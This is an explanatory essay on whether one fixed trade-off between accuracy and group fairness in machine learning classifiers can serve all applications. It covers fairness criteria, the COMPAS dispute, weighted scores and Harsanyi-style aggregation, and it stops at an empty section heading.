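# Fairness and accuracy in machine learning: whether one fixed trade-off can serve every application

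## Accuracy, group fairness and the two meanings of a trade-off

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning research that studies how evenly automated predictions and decisions treat different groups of people, such as men and women, or Black and white defendants. It has grown fast since about 2012, as lenders, employers, hospitals and courts have come to rely on statistical predictions to decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. Developers have traditionally judged these systems by how often their predictions come true. Fairness researchers also measure the difference in treatment between groups. The two goals often conflict, so a developer who narrows that difference may have to accept more mistakes. Researchers disagree about how many more mistakes are worth accepting, and whether a single answer could serve a lender, a hospital and a court.

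### Classifiers and their mistakes

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, usually in two steps. First, a model trained on past cases estimates a probability for each new person, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. A decision rule then turns that probability into a yes or a no, most often with a cut-off, such as lending to everyone above 80%. D = 1 means that the classifier selects the person, and D = 0 that it rejects them. Y = 1 means that the person is qualified, which for a loan means that they would repay it. Nobody knows Y when the decision is made. A is the person's group, and a group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

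Selecting a qualified person is a true positive, and selecting an unqualified one a false positive. Rejecting a qualified person is a false negative, and rejecting an unqualified one a true negative. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are true positives or true negatives. An invented example with two groups of 100 applicants shows how the counts work:

| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Base rate | Accuracy |
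|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| Group 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 20% | 85% |

The classifier gets 165 of 200 people right, an accuracy of 82.5%.

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, which few decision makers would agree with. A utility matrix instead assigns a value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) points out that accuracy is the special case in which each correct decision is worth 1 and each mistake 0. In a deliberately simple example from *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022), a bank earns 10% interest on a loan that the borrower repays, loses the whole sum on a default, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting an applicant. For a loan of 100, the four values are +10, −100,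 0 and 0.

If the 200 applicants in the table each asked for such a loan, the bank would earn 500 from the 50 borrowers who repay and lose 1,500 on the 15 who default, for a net loss of 1,000. Rejecting everyone would be the right decision for only 130 people, an accuracy of 65%, but the bank would lose nothing. A bank with this matrix should lend only when the probability of repayment is above about 91%, whereas the cut-off that maximises accuracy is 50%. Accuracy is therefore sometimes a poor proxy for what the decision maker wants.

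Hertweck and colleagues give the applicants, as decision subjects, their own matrix. An applicant scores +10 for receiving a loan and repaying it, −5 for receiving one and defaulting, −1 for being refused a loan they would have repaid, and 0 for being refused one they would have defaulted on. The penalty for refusal is only −1 because they assume that another bank will approve the applicant, which would not hold for somebody whom every bank's model rejects. With these numbers, the average member of group 1 gains 3.4 from the classifier above, and the average member of group 2 gains 0.65. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) starts from the same kind of matrix and adds a regulator, who judges a decision policy by how unequally it distributes utility across groups.

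### Four definitions of group fairness

Most work on group fairness uses simpler statistics. A fairness criterion requires one of these statistics to be equal across groups, and any remaining difference between groups is called the disparity.

Demographic parity (or statistical parity) requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

In the example, the classifier selects 50% of group 1 and 15% of group 2, a gap of 35 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to the criterion, which takes no account of Y. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates match. Second, it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. In the example, a perfect predictor would select 50 people from group 1 and 20 from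 group 2. Any rule that selects equal numbers from both must make at least 30 mistakes, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares only qualified people and requires equal true positive rates:

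P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

A qualified member of group 1 has an 80% chance of selection and a qualified member of group 2 has a 50% chance, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

Equalised odds is stricter. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

The false positive rates in the example are 20% and 6.25%, so the classifier fails on both counts. A perfect predictor would satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues see this as the great advantage of these criteria, because better predictions also make them easier to meet. But the advantage depends on Y being the right thing to predict, and in practice Y is a label, a recorded outcome. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of re-arrest, which stands in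 for reoffending in criminal justice data and misleads if the police arrest one group more readily than another.

Predictive parity turns the condition round and asks what a selection is worth as evidence:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 2)

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who are qualified, is 80% in group 1 and 67% in group 2.

Group 1's figures are higher on all four criteria, but accuracy is 5 percentage points higher for group 2. Four in five members of group 2 are unqualified, so a classifier could reach 80% accuracy there by rejecting everyone. Saying that the model "works better" for group 2 would leave out that it rejects half of the group's qualified applicants.

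Wilms and Heitz show that each of these statistics is the average utility of the decision subjects under a particular utility matrix, so using one means assuming how much each outcome is worth to them. The selection rate, for instance, assigns a utility of 1 to everyone selected and 0 to everyone else. This is only right if a loan is as good for a person who will default as for one who will repay. The assumption is even less plausible for a medical treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy.

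### Why the criteria rarely hold together

Chouldechova derived an equation that ties the rates together within any one group. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, it reads:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Group 1 gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and group 2 gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, matching the counts. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Predictive parity and equalised odds therefore conflict whenever base rates are unequal.

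*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. With predictive parity as defined above, prediction need not be quite perfect. A classifier that never selects an unqualified person has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it can pass both tests even if it misses many qualified people. Few real classifiers come close to that. Some pairs of criteria are also compatible. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that equal opportunity and predictive parity can hold together despite unequal base rates if the false positive rates are allowed to differ. If the classifier in the example selected 16 of the 20 qualified people in group 2 and only 4 of the 80 unqualified, both groups would have a true positive rate and a PPV of 80%, but the false positive rates would be 20% and 5%.

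This equation explains the best-known dispute over fairness in machine learning. COMPAS is a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were right. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Given that difference, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have at least one error rate that differs between the groups. Whoever deploys a score in these conditions has to give up either predictive parity or equal error rates.

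### Dominance, the frontier and two ways to choose

Suppose the lender keeps its decisions for group 1 as they are and can choose among four ways of treating group 2. Classifier A is the one from the first table.

| Classifier | Group 2: true positives | Group 2: false positives | Overall accuracy | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 82.5% | 30 points |
| B | 14 | 11 | 81.5% | 10 points |
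| C | 16 | 16 | 80.0% | 0 points |
| D | 12 | 10 | 81.0% | 20 points |

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is more accurate and more even. No classifier in the table dominates A, B or C, and these three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable classifiers that no other attainable classifier dominates. C satisfies equalised odds exactly, since its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20% in both groups. Its PPV is 80% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, as Chouldechova's equation requires.

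Whether B dominates D depends on which objectives one lists, even though dominance seems to need no value judgement. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, count each group's error rate as a separate objective and measure fairness by the gap between the two rates. B then no longer dominates D. Both make 20 mistakes in group 1, but B makes 17 in group 2 and D makes 18, so D has the smaller gap. Philosophers call a move from B to D levelling down, because it shrinks the gap by making group 2 worse off without making anyone better off.

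To pick a single point from the frontier, somebody has to say what a reduction in disparity is worth. One method is a weighted sum, for example

score = accuracy − λ × gap

where λ is the exchange rate, the number of accuracy points worth giving up to close the gap by one point. Moving from A to B costs 1 point of accuracy and closes 20 points of the gap, or 0.05 per point. Moving from B to C costs 1.5 points and closes 10, or 0.15 per point. So A wins for any λ below 0.05, B between 0.05 and 0.15, and C above that.

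The other method is to maximise accuracy, or some other utility, subject to a limit on the disparity. Hardt and colleagues do this with the limit at zero. A limit of 15 points would lead the lender to B. Liang and colleagues note that a constraint still implies a weight, even though nobody sets it directly. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the optimisation problem, the rate at which accuracy falls as the limit is tightened. A lender who sets the limit at 15 points makes the same choice as one who sets λ at 0.1, perhaps without having considered the weight. In another population, the same limit could imply a much higher or lower weight.

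### What is attainable and what is acceptable

People use "trade-off" to mean both the set of available options and the choice among them. *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies* (Hoberg and Baumgärtner, 2014) traces the distinction to the political philosopher Brian Barry, who in 1965 separated the feasibility of combinations of values from their desirability. For classifiers, feasibility concerns which combinations of accuracy and disparity are achievable, and desirability concerns how much accuracy is worth giving up to reduce disparity.

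Which pairs of accuracy and fairness are attainable is a factual question about the data and the models, and better data or a better model can change the answer. The answer also depends on the chosen measures. Wilms and Heitz prove that the best attainable frontier depends on the population, both parties' utility functions and the fairness score. Somebody has to choose those functions and that score before anyone can compute the frontier. Once these are chosen, two people with opposite politics should be able to compute the same one.

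They need not agree on where to stop along it. Going from A to B gives loans to 4 more qualified and 6 more unqualified members of group 2. With the utilities from the lending example, the applicants gain 14 in total and the bank loses 560. The lender cannot determine from more data whether that is a good exchange. Many people who would refuse it for loans would accept the same counts in a screening test for a dangerous disease. Liang and colleagues decline to say which preferences are right, but they expect preferences to vary, citing an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in which 31% of subjects chose an allocation that left everyone worse off but more equal.

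Hertweck and colleagues kept the two questions apart in their analysis of a public dataset of German loan applicants. They tried about 40,000 combinations of cut-offs for men and women, with two objectives: the bank's profit and the welfare of the worse-off sex among people who would repay. About 35 of the resulting rules were undominated, and most of those would lose the bank money. Computation could not settle the choice among the profitable ones. Hertweck and colleagues suggest a few that the bank and the applicants' representatives might like, and they say openly that no theory guides this choice.

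A claim of universality can be about whether accuracy and fairness conflict or about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and the two claims are independent. Someone could think that accuracy and fairness conflict in every application, or in none, without having a view on how to weigh them. Someone could also think that the same loss of accuracy is justified for a given gain in fairness everywhere, while expecting the frontier of achievable combinations to differ from one hospital or bank to the next. A proof about frontiers would not refute that view, and agreement on how to weigh the two would not establish whether they conflict.

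There are three positions on these questions. The first is that the right balance depends on the application, so evaluators should report utility and fairness separately and leave the weighting to those responsible for the decision. Tolan argues for settling trade-offs case by case, and Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, compare medical imaging systems across the whole range of trade-offs for this reason. The second position is that evaluators should combine the objectives into a composite score, whose formula sets the same trade-off for everyone who uses it. The third is that there is no general conflict to balance. Hertweck and colleagues, whose own framework is designed to manage the conflict, concede in a footnote citing Cooper and Abrams that the two goals do not always conflict.

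## The case for letting the application set the balance

Özbulak and colleagues designed their evaluation framework to let practitioners study the trade-offs that matter in their own application, without "imposing any pre-determined balance among objectives or assuming a universal trade-off structure". *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021), a theoretical study of how well algorithms can learn when someone has tampered with the training data, similarly calls the exchange rate λ "likely to be application-dependent". It leaves the choice to whoever issues the classifier, who may have legal and ethical considerations. Tolan argues that developers have to pick constraints that suit the domain, because the fairness criteria conflict and each is flawed, or even harmful, in some contexts.

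These arguments are short and leave gaps. Özbulak and colleagues point out that the tension between utility and fairness varies with the data and the model. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessment, adds that the tension's practical importance depends on the domain's own fairness measures and the models already in use. Both observations concern what is attainable and don't settle how much accuracy to give up for a smaller fairness gap. Tolan's premise implies that somebody has to choose a fairness criterion, but a person could accept that premise and still choose equal opportunity for every application.

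A fuller version of the argument needs premises about costs, duties and values:

1. Mistakes cost different amounts in different applications, and different people pay for them.
2. The fairness measure that captures what is at stake differs between applications.
3. The decision maker's legal duties differ too.
4. Reasonable people who agree on all of this can still disagree about how much accuracy a smaller disparity is worth.
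5. Someone who evaluates classifiers in general, for instance to publish a benchmark, does not know where others will use them.
6. Evaluators can report accuracy and disparity separately and leave the weighting to people who know the use.

A general evaluation should not fix the weights on fairness and accuracy, because an evaluator who fixed them would recommend the wrong classifier in some applications without knowing which ones.

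### Cancer screening and furniture catalogues

Take two new classifiers. A has an accuracy of 0.90 and a true positive gap of 0.20, and B has an accuracy of 0.87 and a gap of 0.05. An evaluator scores both with

value = accuracy − w × gap

where w is the exchange rate. The two tie when 0.90 − 0.20w = 0.87 − 0.05w, which gives w = 0.03/0.15 = 0.2. B wins for any higher w, and A for any lower one.

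Choosing a side requires knowing what the mistakes are. Suppose each classifier examines 2,000 people, half of them in each group, and looks for something that is true of 100 people per group. The following invented counts fit the scores:

| | Missed in group 1 | Missed in group 2 | False alarms | Accuracy | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 160 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 235 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

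B finds 15 more people in group 2 and raises 75 more false alarms, which is five false alarms for each extra person found.

In screening for a treatable cancer, a false alarm means an anxious week and a second test, while a missed case can mean death. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, A's 160 false alarms and 40 missed cases do as much harm as 160 + 20 × 40 = 960 false alarms. B's 235 false alarms and 25 missed cases do as much harm as 235 + 20 × 25 = 735, so the clinic should use B. Suppose a retailer uses the same two classifiers to decide who receives a garden furniture catalogue. A wasted catalogue costs 4 and a missed buyer loses the retailer 8 in profit, so a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm. A's mistakes then cost as much as 160 + 2 × 40 = 240 wasted catalogues and B's as much as 235 + 2 × 25 = 285, so the retailer should use A. The people it misses lose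 very little, since they can find the furniture in a shop.

The relative harm of the two kinds of error determines w. Suppose one missed person is as bad as r false alarms. Accuracy already counts each missed person as one mistake, so the score must penalize each one by a further r − 1 mistakes. Group 1's misses are the same under both classifiers, and widening the gap from 0 to 1 would add 100 misses among 2,000 people, or one for every 20. Therefore w = (r − 1)/20.

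| | r | w | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 20 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Furniture catalogue | 2 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 20 in the formula comes from the population. If the cancer were ten times rarer, the same costs would give w = 19/200, or about 0.1, and A would be the better choice even for screening, because a gap of the same size would leave far fewer people undiagnosed. Özbulak and colleagues describe a real case of the opposite situation. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, is more common among Black patients, but data from them are scarce, so the group with the most to lose from missed cases is also the one developers can serve least well.

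So far, w only corrects for the fact that accuracy counts a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Someone who also values equality itself, and so minds that group 2 gets a worse service than group 1, would add a further amount, e, so that w = (r − 1)/20 + e. For the catalogue, they would prefer B only if e were above 0.15. Few people would set e that high for garden furniture, but many might for a job advertisement, since nobody can apply for a job they never hear about. "Advertising" is therefore too broad a category to have a single w.

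### Which gap matters, and what the law requires

The true positive gap suits cancer screening because missed cases do the most harm. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) argues more generally that what is fair in one scenario may be unfair in another, so developers need to understand the application before they define fairness. Selbst and four co-authors contrast hiring with criminal justice in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). When software screens résumés, a false negative ends a candidate's chances, while a false positive creates a little extra work for the employer, because an interview follows. In criminal justice, a false positive keeps someone locked up, so equal false positive rates may matter most.

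Judging models by the wrong type of error can make the worse one look better. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) compares methods for improving the fairness of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Reweighting brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group by ethnicity, gender and insurance. It also cut the median true positive rate across ethnic groups to roughly 0.15–0.45, compared with 0.70–0.96 for the original model and the other interventions. Anyone who compared only false positive rates would have chosen the reweighted model, which misses more than half of the patients who die.

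Some measures also reward bad behaviour. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, imagine a college that must satisfy predictive parity, so that equal shares of the men and women it admits go on to succeed. The college has been stricter with women than with men. It could meet the criterion by lowering the bar for women and admitting many more good students. But if it wants to admit as few extra people as possible, it can instead admit a handful of women it expects to drop out. Favier and Calders prove that optimising a model for both performance and a fairness measure often requires deliberate mistakes of this kind. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had shown earlier that equal opportunity does not require such mistakes when the decision maker maximises a simple utility. Changing w would not make predictive parity a good target for the college.

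The law adds duties that no weighted sum expresses well. In US employment law, regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Selbst and colleagues stress that this threshold is only the first step. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and a business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Wilms and Heitz also mention a legal obligation to search for such alternatives. If A and B were hiring tests, a court would have to decide whether B's lower accuracy makes it less effective for that job. Selbst and colleagues add that the rules depend on the protected attribute, the setting (schooling, employment or housing), and who is discriminating. A general evaluator would need all three facts to determine what the law requires.

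### Abstraction from context

Selbst and colleagues trace the urge to fix a formula to a habit that serves computer scientists well elsewhere. They describe a component only by its inputs and outputs so that others can reuse it anywhere. A good binary classification algorithm, for example, works on both loan defaults and reoffending. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers have carried this habit over by defining fairness as a "portable module" and optimising a cost function that combines it with accuracy. The score in the example, accuracy − w × gap, has this form. This is an error, they argue, because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and a classifier is only one part of such a system. A formula that suits one court may not suit a court in the next jurisdiction.

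The most telling example concerns pretrial risk scores. A developer might guarantee that, with certain cut-offs, the racial disparity in recommendations will stay below some limit. But judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, and they may depart from them more often for one group than for another. The disparity in who goes to jail can then exceed the guaranteed limit. An evaluator who measures only the classifier's output would miss this, and adjusting the trade-off weight w would not help.

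This criticism also counts against separate reporting. If the gap in a classifier's output is a poor measure of fairness, reporting it in its own column is not much better than adding it to a score. Supporters of separate reporting have to make a weaker claim, that the output gap is useful evidence for somebody who also knows the setting. Özbulak and colleagues, who cite Selbst and colleagues, take this position and present their own analyses as explorations that hold only under stated assumptions.

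Evaluators know least about the setting when a system is general-purpose. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that models serving as personal assistants and as tools in education, law and healthcare raise too many distinct considerations for one universal construct of unfairness. It recommends that evaluators begin by writing down what they want to measure, in which outputs and for which population. An evaluator who can specify these things has less reason to avoid choosing a weight. A hospital that tests two screening models for its own patients knows the disease, the follow-up procedure and roughly how much harm a missed case does, so it can and should choose w. The publishers of a public benchmark for cancer screening also know a good deal about the setting. If every plausible w for the disease lies above 0.2, they can say that B is better without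 settling on an exact figure. The argument rules out a single weight across unrelated uses, but it is much weaker against a single weight within one use.

### Whether people's preferences follow the application

The best direct test found little evidence that people choose different balances for different applications, although one might expect them to if the right balance depends on the application. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the US about automated systems for prison sentencing, health insurance, mortgages and hiring. Each participant considered one scenario. Those who weighed fairness against accuracy chose among four systems, ranging from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. In the prison scenario, 80% chose one of the two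 more accurate systems, compared with 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. Preferences did not differ significantly between scenarios.

The survey could detect large effects of context. When participants weighed fairness against the risk that an employee could find out whose sensitive data had trained the system, majorities put fairness first for prison (63%) and hiring (76%) but privacy first for mortgages (60%) and insurance (54%), and these differences were significant. However, only about 100 people weighed fairness against accuracy in each scenario, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference of 12 points. All four scenarios also involve high stakes, and hair colour has none of the history that makes racial disparities so serious. The results provide little evidence about cancer screening and catalogues. They do support the premise that people disagree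 about the same application, since between a fifth and a third of participants in every scenario preferred the fairer systems.

An earlier experiment also found less variation than its designers expected. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, predicted that people would care about equal error rates in criminal risk assessment and equal accuracy in medicine. They recruited 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each worker answered up to 20 questions, each time comparing two equally accurate algorithms' decisions about ten people and naming the more discriminatory algorithm. Demographic parity fitted the answers best in both scenarios, even when the researchers explained the alternatives and did the arithmetic. But the workers were not asked which algorithm a hospital should use,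 and because the algorithms were equally accurate, they did not have to weigh fairness against accuracy.

It is also unclear whether high stakes lead people to favour fairness or accuracy. In the cancer example, treating missed cases as more serious raised w and favoured the more even classifier. But Bosri and colleagues report that earlier research found people put accuracy first, particularly in high-stakes settings such as medicine. Respondents may take "accuracy" to mean that sick people get the right diagnosis, in which case their answers agree with the example. Some respondents in Bosri and colleagues' own survey regarded any wrong result as unfair in itself.

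Preferences about fairness can also vary within an application. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports that most of the stakeholders in its study applied different fairness measures to different features of the data. If that pattern is common, a single balance for each application is too coarse, and a bank might need different weights for, say, age and sex.

Surveys record what people think, and the majority could be wrong about the right balance. The claim that this balance varies between applications rests mainly on differences in the consequences of errors and in the populations affected, which do not depend on what anyone prefers.

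### One formula with many inputs

A universalist can accept that costs differ and reply that a single rule could take them as inputs. A doctor who sets doses by body weight gives different patients different amounts and still follows one rule. *First-See-Then-Design* contains a rule of this kind for the decision maker's best cut-off:

cut-off = (C00 + C10) / (C00 + C10 + C11 + C01)

The first digit is the decision and the second is the true outcome. C11 and C00 are the benefits of rightly selecting and rightly rejecting someone, and C10 and C01 are the costs of wrongly selecting and wrongly rejecting someone. For the bank in the earlier lending example, the formula gives 100/110, the same 91% cut-off. For the cancer clinic, with costs of 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed case, it gives 1/21, so the clinic should recall anyone whose probability of cancer is above about 5%. The retailer's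 cut-off is one third. The same rule produces all three cut-offs, so differences in costs do not by themselves refute universalism.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, extend the idea to fairness. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, whose clients risk arrest if they miss a court date. The office could pay for rides to court, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated such a programme using the records of 22,283 cases. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed dates per dollar favours clients who live near the courthouse. With a budget of $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away. To let the office weigh this disparity, they propose a utility of the form

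utility = average value of outcomes − Σ λ_g × |spending per client in group g − spending per client overall|

The policymaker sets each λ_g and the constants used to value an outcome. These constants specify how much attending court matters relative to receiving a ride, and how much more both matter for people who often encounter the police. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues criticise universal rules such as equal error rates for ignoring consequences, yet their own framework is general enough to use almost anywhere.

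People who want the application to set the balance have two good replies. The first is that they can adopt such a formula without conceding anything, because it cannot rank A against B until somebody supplies r, the base rates and λ, none of which a general evaluator has. They object to scores that have these constants already filled in.

The other reply is that costs do not determine the value of equality. *First-See-Then-Design* compares two theories of justice in an example with German credit data. If the lender aims to make the worse-off group as well off as possible, with separate cut-offs for each group, it can keep about 98% of its maximum utility. If it aims to remove all inequality between the groups, it keeps less than 75%. The lender cannot work out which theory to adopt by estimating the cost of a default. A universalist may answer that one theory is correct everywhere, or appeal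 to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that favours adding up individual utilities with fixed weights. Evidence about lending or medicine cannot refute such claims.

But even if philosophers proved that e is the same everywhere, that would not justify a universal w. In the example, w = (r − 1)/20 + e, so w would still vary, because r differs between cancer and catalogue applications and the 20 changes with the population. A universal exchange rate could apply only to a score that measured utility properly instead of accuracy, on a scale that could compare lives with lost sales. Most evaluations report accuracy or something close to it, and for them a fixed weight is wrong whichever side is right about equality.

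### What the balance depends on

The best defence of letting the application set the balance is to say what the balance depends on. Otherwise, a decision maker could use "it depends on the application" to excuse any choice. Hertweck and colleagues address this with six questions. The first two are what the decision maker and the decision subjects each gain or lose from each outcome. The next two are which groups to compare and which members have an equal claim to consideration, such as everyone who would repay a loan. The last two are whether justice requires equality or some other pattern, such as doing the best for the worst-off group, and how strongly to pursue fairness when it conflicts with the decision maker's utility.

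Outsiders can check many of these answers. A bank that claims to lose 100 on every default can show its accounts, and a critic can dispute its choice of groups. The sceptic is partly right about the last question, which is harder because no theory guides the answer. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the same six steps, the answer simply expresses how much the people consulted care about fairness and how much they mind losing utility. Hertweck and colleagues add that people find it hard to weigh the two before they know how large the trade-off is.

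The other answers still narrow the choice considerably. In the cancer example, costs and prevalence set w at 0.95 without any judgment about equality. To defend preferring A, a clinic would need more than the claim that values differ. It would have to argue that a missed cancer is less than five times as bad as a false alarm, that the disease is much rarer than the figures indicate, or that a wider gap between the groups is good.

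The balances chosen for different applications can also be checked for consistency. If the balance depends on costs, populations, duties and values, two applications that match in all of these should have the same balance. Suppose a bank accepts a three-point loss of accuracy to close a gap between men and women, but refuses the same loss to close an equal gap between ethnic groups. It may have a good reason, such as a difference in base rates or in the law. Without one, it cannot justify the different treatment by saying that the balance depends on the application.

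## The case for combining accuracy and fairness into one number

Supporters of composite scores argue that consistency implies a formula, so a bank that can justify all its choices together already has one, even if it has never written it down. Their argument from principle rests on a theorem about coherent preferences, and their practical argument starts from the fact that somebody has to pick a model.

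### Harsanyi's theorem, from people to measures

The theorem comes from a welfare economics paper, Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which asked how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Suppose the members and the society all follow expected utility theory, which gives every outcome a number and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

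Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, replaces the members of society with measures. Take an agent who cares about several measures of accuracy and fairness. For each measure M, a utility function u_M gives the value to the agent of each possible score. It has to rise with the score, but it can flatten out for someone who cares little about improvements beyond a certain level. Now imagine one specialist per measure, who cares about nothing else. Kinney's main premise, which he labels D, is that if every specialist is indifferent between two lotteries over scores, the agent must be indifferent too. It follows that

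overall value = α + Σ w_M × u_M(score on M)

where α is a constant and each w_M is a weight.

The proof is short when there are only two measures. This version is adapted from *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), which uses the example of dividing fruit between two people. The utilities of accuracy and fairness each have a scale from 0 to 1, and V(a, f) is the overall value of an algorithm with utilities a and f, with V(0, 0) = 0.

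1. Compare two coin tosses. One yields an algorithm with (a, f) or an algorithm with (0, 0). The other yields (a, 0) or (0, f).
2. In both tosses, the accuracy specialist has an even chance of a and of 0, and the fairness specialist has an even chance of f and of 0. Neither has a preference, so by D the agent has none.
3. Equal expected values mean that ½V(a, f) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, f), so V(a, f) = V(a, 0) + V(0, f).
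4. To the accuracy specialist, a utility of a is worth exactly as much as a probability a of getting 1 and otherwise 0. Fairness stays at 0 throughout, so D applies again and V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). In the same way, V(0, f) = f × V(0, 1).
5. With w_A for V(1, 0) and w_F for V(0, 1), the result is V(a, f) = w_A × a + w_F × f.

The sum adds utilities, not the measures themselves, so the last section's score, accuracy − w × gap, follows only for someone whose utility functions are linear.

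### COMPAS under different weights

Kinney applies the formula to the COMPAS scores of 7,212 defendants in Broward County. He turns each score from 0 to 10 into a probability of reoffending, so that a 7 becomes 0.7. He then uses two standard measures, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, to assess how close the probabilities come to the outcomes. To measure equal opportunity, he compares the average risk that COMPAS assigned to Black defendants who did not reoffend, nearly 44%, with the average for other defendants who did not reoffend, 29%. All three measures are zero at best and otherwise negative. Kinney's first utility function is 1/x, where x is a measure's distance from zero.

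| | Measure | Utility 1/x | Utility after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.459 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.740 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −0.145 | 6.90 | 1.93 |

The weights have to be positive and add up to one. With a third on each measure, COMPAS has a value of 3.48. Its value is highest, at 6.90, for somebody who puts all the weight on equal opportunity, which is odd for an algorithm best known for being unfair. Kinney suggests either accepting that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair, or penalizing unfairness more heavily by changing its utility function to ln(1/x), which gives the values in the last column. With that change, COMPAS has the highest value for people who care only about the Brier score.

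The puzzle comes from the units, so neither remedy is needed. If Kinney had recorded the gap as 14.5 percentage points, 1/x would have been 0.069, and people who care only about equal opportunity would have given COMPAS the lowest score, even with the same preferences. Utilities have no natural unit, so we can't tell which of two people with different weights likes an algorithm more by comparing the scores they give it. Kinney warns that a single value means very little and that the score is for comparing algorithms under fixed weights, but his illustration includes only one algorithm.

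Of the two classifiers from the last section, A has an error rate of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, and B has an error rate of 0.13 and a gap of 0.05. With 1/x for both measures and half the weight on each, A scores (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 and B scores (7.7 + 20)/2 = 13.8. With Kinney's revised function, ln(1/x), for the gap, A scores (10 + 1.6)/2 = 5.8 and B scores (7.7 + 3.0)/2 = 5.3. The revision was meant to be harder on unfairness, but it switches the choice from B to A, the less fair classifier. At any gap below 1, an extra point of disparity lowers the score less under ln(1/x) than under 1/x. Two people who agree on the weights can therefore still choose different classifiers if they use different functions.

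### Do the premises hold?

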